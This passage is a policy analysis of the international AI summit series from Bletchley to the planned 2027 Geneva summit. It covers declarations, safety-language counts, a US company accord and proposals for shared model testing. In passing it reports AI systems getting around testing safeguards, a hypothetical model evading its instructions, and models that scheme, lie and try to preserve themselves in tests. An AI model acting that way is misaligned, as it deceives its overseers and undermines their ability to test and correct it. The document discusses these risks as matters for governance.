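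The plan would only partly limit the hosts' control. A steering committee would set the Track 1 agenda, but each host would keep final authority over what its summit produces. A host with France's 2025 priorities could let the core group meet and then leave its conclusions out of the closing statement. The troika might not prevent this, because it consists of hosts, and three consecutive hosts may all prefer a broad agenda.

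A separate channel avoids the problem, but quiet cooperation between institutes does not put companies and ministers under the pressure of a public deadline, as the summits do.

### What governments did instead

No host has adopted the two-track model. India's summit drew delegates from more than 100 countries, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, and its organisers divided the work among seven groups. The Swiss government has set two priorities for the Geneva summit, innovation and trustworthy AI, and La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) mentions no core group or separate track.

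Parts of the plan have come about anyway. The series has hosts through 2028, which is about as much notice as the memo recommended. The Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* reported that the Swiss president has called India a key partner for Geneva. This friendly contact between two hosts is still well short of a troika with a shared plan.

The idea of a separate forum gained more support. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led an appeal on advanced AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) justifies the appeal by citing recent systems that got around testing safeguards. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). About 30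 countries had signed by early November, including Canada and South Africa, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

Leaders met by video on 28 October. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that on 9 November governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The pledge's text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), is a different document from the Paris statement of 2025. The declaration stresses that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

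All this took about seven weeks. Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted that a serious incident might change what governments were willing to do, and he seems to have been right. He had expected the United States and Britain to lead, but the push came from smaller countries. Norway, Finland, Singapore, Canada and South Africa can exchange warnings, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is based in any of them.

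Singapore is pursuing both broad and small-group cooperation. In September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A month later Wong suggested that small groups of interested countries from different regions should develop the practical tools. Countries would join because they wanted to do the work, which would avoid arguments over who counts as a leading AI power.

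These new meetings weaken Velasco's original case for the summits, which relied on there being no other forum focused on advanced AI. The summits' remaining advantage is their record of getting American and Chinese officials into the same meeting.

The United States set up its own arrangement on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page voluntary accord. Basu reports that it includes "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluators and independent board oversight. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems.

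The accord covers some of the same ground as the Seoul commitments, but with a much smaller group of six companies. All six are American, while the Seoul signatories included companies from other countries. If one of the six found a model evading its instructions, its auditors and board might be told, but nothing reported about the accord suggests that a foreign government would be. A separate federal process for early access to new models is confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the rules of that process.

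The accord is therefore some evidence that oversight of American developers is moving to national channels, although it leaves much of the work to the companies. It is weak evidence that the summits' decline caused the move, because the signing followed the hacking incidents and international work on the same risks was growing that month.

American policy does not entirely rule out a core group. The US delegation in New Delhi promoted the "rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). But the United States also endorsed the Delhi declaration, which Brookings, a Washington think tank, sees as a sign that the country may support voluntary, nonbinding cooperation. Track 1 would require only this kind of cooperation, though the United States would still have to accept China as a member.

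## What the India summit did and what Geneva is asked to do

The New Delhi summit moved the series further from the small forum that Velasco and others had proposed. It was the first in a developing country, and India called it the AI Impact Summit. The name reflected a different purpose for the summits, which was to help countries that do not build advanced AI use it for development, get the computing power it needs, and have a say in how the world governs it.

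### The case for "impact"

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, gives the fullest defence of this idea. In the introduction, Nidhi Singh starts from the gap between the few who shape AI systems and the many who will have to adopt them. Adopting countries mostly want to know whether AI will reach remote users, who controls the chips and data behind it, and whether the rules will suit them or the developers. She concludes that spreading AI and improving development are proper aims for international cooperation in their own right, and need not wait until governments have dealt with safety.

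Indian officials also thought time was short. In a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the country's IT ministry, called AI "probably the last opportunity" for developing countries to grow rich before they grow old.

This is a good argument for governments to meet about development, but it doesn't explain why they should do so at this series. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, comes closer to explaining this in a podcast, Singh and Cuéllar (2026), *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*. He attended all four summits and thinks that a global conversation about risks is impossible unless it also takes seriously what each country stands to gain. He compares AI to fossil fuels, which brought poor people cheap fertiliser and transport, while people who were already comfortable often saw little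 more than a business opportunity. On this view, the rest of the world will discuss safety only if the agenda is wide. That would be a strong defence of the New Delhi summit if it had produced some agreement about the risks.

### Advice to the hosts

A few months before the summit, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council accepted its "impact" theme but wanted safety to be considered throughout. Only one of India's seven working groups, which it called chakras, dealt with "safe and trusted AI". Ray gave the example of a system that advises small farmers on pests and crops. If its makers train it for good average accuracy, it may fail in unusual weather, and a confident wrong forecast can do a farmer more harm than a hesitant right one. A group working on agriculture would therefore also need to consider safety. She also noticed that India's AI Safety Institute was missing from the agenda at that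 point.

Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that organises international dialogues, worried that seven themes would dilute what Bletchley had started, and suggested pushing one or two. When Transformer asked Abhishek Singh, the lead organiser, about criticism that the summit had lost focus, he replied, "I don't know why people would say that." He described the agenda as "quite wide and comprehensive", though its breadth was more or less what the critics were complaining about.

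He said the summit had three goals: to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, to present India as the world's provider of AI services, and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms. The second is a national commercial goal, much like France's the year before. But he insisted that the safety of the most advanced models was still on the agenda. The safety group, which Brazil and Japan chaired, was to deliver a shared collection of testing tools and a "global governance framework for AI".

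### What New Delhi produced

The Delhi declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day after most people expected it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The full text, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has a short section on each of the seven themes. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris statement. The signatories "take note" of something six times, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a document without promising to act on it.

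Among other things, they noted the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to computing power, data and models. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter itself. This is a rather weak result, because access to computing power was central to the idea of impact.

The Global AI Impact Commons, a public collection of AI projects that have worked, is more concrete. Each entry records a project's results and what another country would need to copy it. One describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms. Some African countries are trying it out, and a shared common-law tradition helps. Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh warn in the Carnegie collection that the Commons will need steady funding and upkeep, and they would like it to include failures too.

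The safety group's collection of testing tools also survived, and appears in the declaration as the "Trusted AI Commons", a name already in use before the summit. Tejas Bharadwaj, another of the Carnegie writers, calls it the AI Safety Commons and takes it as a sign that India was still committed to safety. The declaration leaves out the global governance framework and mentions only a "voluntary guidance note" that goes with the tools.

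Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, signed two voluntary commitments. The first was to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems. India's IT ministry hoped this would help governments make policy on jobs and skills, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second was to test their models better in languages and cultures that current tests mostly neglect.

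Abhishek Singh had wanted the usage data, so he can fairly count it as a success, although Anthropic was already publishing such data. The language tests could also help with safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language. But neither commitment mentions severe risks or follows up on what companies promised in Seoul.

### Counting "safety"

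Bharadwaj's table lists 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's, and shows the number of endorsing countries rising from 28 at Bletchley to 92 in New Delhi. Several of these numbers are wrong, although the overall trend is right.

His figures match the texts only if one counts "safe" as well as "safety". For Seoul, reaching 14 also requires counting "safeguards" and the title of the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The exact phrase "AI safety" was most common in Seoul, even though that text is much shorter than Bletchley's, and the steep drop came in Paris.

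| Text | Bharadwaj's count | "safety" | "AI safety" | Countries | US and UK signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 15 | 12 | 4 | 28 | yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 14 | 8 | 7 | 10 | yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 58 | no |
| Delhi declaration, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 90 | yes |

The figure of 92 countries is probably slightly too high. The embassy's list has 87 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). The news agency IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined after 21 February, bringing the total to 91. The embassy's list already includes Bangladesh but not the other two, so the 91 must be 89 countries and two organisations. One more endorser brought the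 total to 92. Bharadwaj seems to have mistaken that total for the number of countries and then added the two organisations again.

The India text still had wider support than any earlier summit text. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, 26 are on the embassy's list, compared with 22 that signed in Paris. But some of the gains were outside the developing world, and seven countries that signed in Paris are missing from the list, including South Africa, Nigeria and Thailand. The African Union Commission is also missing.

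### Why the United States signed

The table is not enough to show that India got the American signature by dropping safety. The United States had signed the two texts that mention safety most, and it refused the Paris text, which mentions safety much less. The change of president in January 2025 explains part of this, so only Paris and New Delhi are evidence of what the Trump administration will accept. Two cases are too few to isolate one cause, especially as the texts differ in many other ways.

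The Paris statement called for sustainable development, gender equality and human rights, and backed a new UN dialogue on AI. American negotiators had reportedly objected to much of this language. The Delhi declaration contains none of it, and adds respect for "national sovereignty" and national laws. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the declaration's wording is voluntary and non-binding, which may also have helped win American support, though any one of these changes might have been enough.

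The speech by the head of the American delegation supports this wider reading. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but doubted that it was much more than "cosmetic". He complained about "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", so his objections went beyond safety. He said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and argued that each country should govern AI for itself.

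He was also promoting American AI exports, and refusing to sign the host's declaration would have been an awkward start. He announced new financing to help developing countries buy American AI, a volunteer corps to help them use it, and a programme to build foreign companies' products into American export packages.

The simple explanation fits Britain even less well. Britain declined to sign the Paris statement because it considered the text too thin on governance and security, but it signed the New Delhi declaration, which covers security in a single vague sentence.

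Leaving out safety may well have made agreement easier, since Kratsios said a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. But the declaration required so little of anyone that Cuba, Iran, Russia and the United States could all endorse it.

### Two views of the summit

Nidhi Singh thinks the breadth of support proves that a developing country can set the terms of a major technology negotiation, and that later hosts will find the new direction hard to reverse. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said in NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that it was good for the world to see AI as more than a race between the United States and China, and that India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea of such a race. Singh is not a detached observer, though, because her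 institution, Carnegie India, advised one of the seven working groups and contributed to the Global AI Impact Commons.

The Brookings team who attended the summit found it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and the more than $200 billion in investment announcements there supports that description. Two Indian companies, Reliance and Adani, made the largest pledges, and much of the money will pay for data centres in India. Adarsh Ranjan warns in the Carnegie collection that India's data centres are mostly in its most water-stressed cities, and that no binding national rules limit how much water they use. So India may well get its computing power, with some harm to its own people, while other developing countries have to rely on the voluntary charter.

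Alanoca and Okolo (2026) are harsher in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, also published by Brookings. They say that companies captured the summit and that the organisers kept civil society out of the main discussions. The summit was open to the public for the first time, and an estimated 300,000 to 600,000 people attended, but the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, raised these problems on a panel that the organisers put in a distant room, in the last session of the last day. With few critics in the main hall, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could play down AI's energy use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human".

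Both sides have a point, because Nidhi Singh is mainly talking about governments, while Alanoca and Okolo are mainly talking about everybody else. More governments from developing countries had a voice in New Delhi than at any earlier summit, but it is much less clear that their citizens did.

As in Paris, much of the safety work took place outside the main programme. Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, and researchers from South Africa, India and Brazil planned to launch a Global South Research Network on AI Safety. The network is a small response to the complaint that the field ignores developing countries.

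### The plans for Geneva

The next summit will take place at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, sets out two priorities in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The first is to use AI for "prosperity and progress for all", which keeps much of India's agenda, and the second is to encourage AI's "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

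So the word "safe" is back, but it now describes how people use AI. Governments at Bletchley were worried about the unintended behaviour of advanced models, which careful users can do little about. The Swiss plan leaves room for new developments, though, so the hosts could still add advanced AI to it.

The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti to shape the summit's direction and recruit senior participants. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. A series of "Road to Geneva" events will collect ideas from governments, companies, researchers and civil society. One in Lausanne in September covered digital sovereignty, security and AI governance, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

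La Télé puts the cost of the Geneva summit at nearly six million Swiss francs and reports that sponsors are to have no influence. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, was confident of success despite the rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

The rule on sponsors would address part of Alanoca and Okolo's complaint. They also want civil society to help design the agenda, the dates to suit people from different regions, and participants to get support if they struggle with visas or with prices in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. Most of this would cost little, but the travel support would take a noticeable share of six million francs.

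### Proposals for Geneva

The first of Bharadwaj's two suggestions is that Switzerland should help governments agree on what "secure" and "trustworthy" mean in practice, and then on norms that developers could comply with. This would fill a gap, since the Delhi declaration uses both words without defining them. It would also be slow, because part of the appeal of such words is that each government can interpret them in its own way.

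His second suggestion is to start talks on an institution like CERN that would audit AI models independently for the whole world. Testing is expensive, and mostly big technology companies and government institutes can do it now. A shared body would give developing countries and start-ups access to the same tools. He thinks governments have little interest in a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and presents the audit body as a more modest proposal.

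Gianotti knows how to run a laboratory funded jointly by many countries, but an AI auditor would differfrom CERN in an important way. CERN's physicists run experiments on machines that the laboratory owns, whereas an auditor would need access to models that belong to private companies, most of the leading ones American. The body could begin without Washington's permission by testing models that anyone can download, or those of companies that volunteer. But it would then miss the models that worry people most, unless their developers chose to take part.

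Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* calls for standardised monitoring of AI systems so that governments, researchers and communities can check how the systems perform. It says the Delhi declaration emphasises transparency and usage data, but the declaration mentions neither. A separate undertaking by thirteen companies covers usage data, and Geneva would be a natural place to ask what those companies have published.

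Cuéllar hopes Geneva will look at how AI is changing families, companies and other organisations from the inside. He admits this is not necessarily a subject for summits and agreements, though he thinks it could lead to scientific cooperation. His biggest worry is losing control of AI, a risk he thinks people still underestimate. He points to models that scheme, lie and, in controlled tests, try to preserve themselves. He would like countries to share what they learn about testing for such behaviour, but he does not want to slow development.

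The worry would make a better agenda than the hope, and Cuéllar supplies the questions for it. He found the promises companies made in Seoul too general, and asks what tests they will run, how much they will involve outsiders, what they will publish, and whom they will tell when something goes wrong. Delegates could ask the companies these questions directly at a summit they all attend.

### Overlap with the UN

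The Swiss also have to explain what their summit adds to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The UN telecommunications agency held its annual AI summit there the same week (Euronews, *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva*, 2026).

Rösti announced the date of the 2027 summit in his speech at the Dialogue. Speaking for about forty countries, he said that AI governance should put people first and rest on human rights, and he called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. For 2027, Switzerland wants to stress the participation of developing countries and better connect standards and science with practical uses. Nearly all of this would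 also fit the UN Dialogue.

The summit series helped create this rival forum. In the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatory countries reaffirmed their commitment to start the Dialogue. This strengthened the forum best placed to take over the wider agenda, which weakens the case for "impact" as the purpose of the summits.

The UN lacks serious American interest. Kratsios criticised the UN Dialogue by name five months before it opened, accusing it of keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear". The United States then took part only at working level, whereas Kratsios himself had led its delegation to the New Delhi summit. The Geneva summit therefore has a better chance than the UN of attracting senior American officials and the heads of the leading companies.

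That advantage is useful for discussing access to computing power, since American companies control so much of it. It matters even more for severe risks, because governments can learn little about the most advanced models without the companies that build them. Of the proposals, shared testing for loss of control probably suits Geneva best. It overlaps little with Rösti's priorities at the UN, it can start on a small budget, and countries could do it voluntarily.
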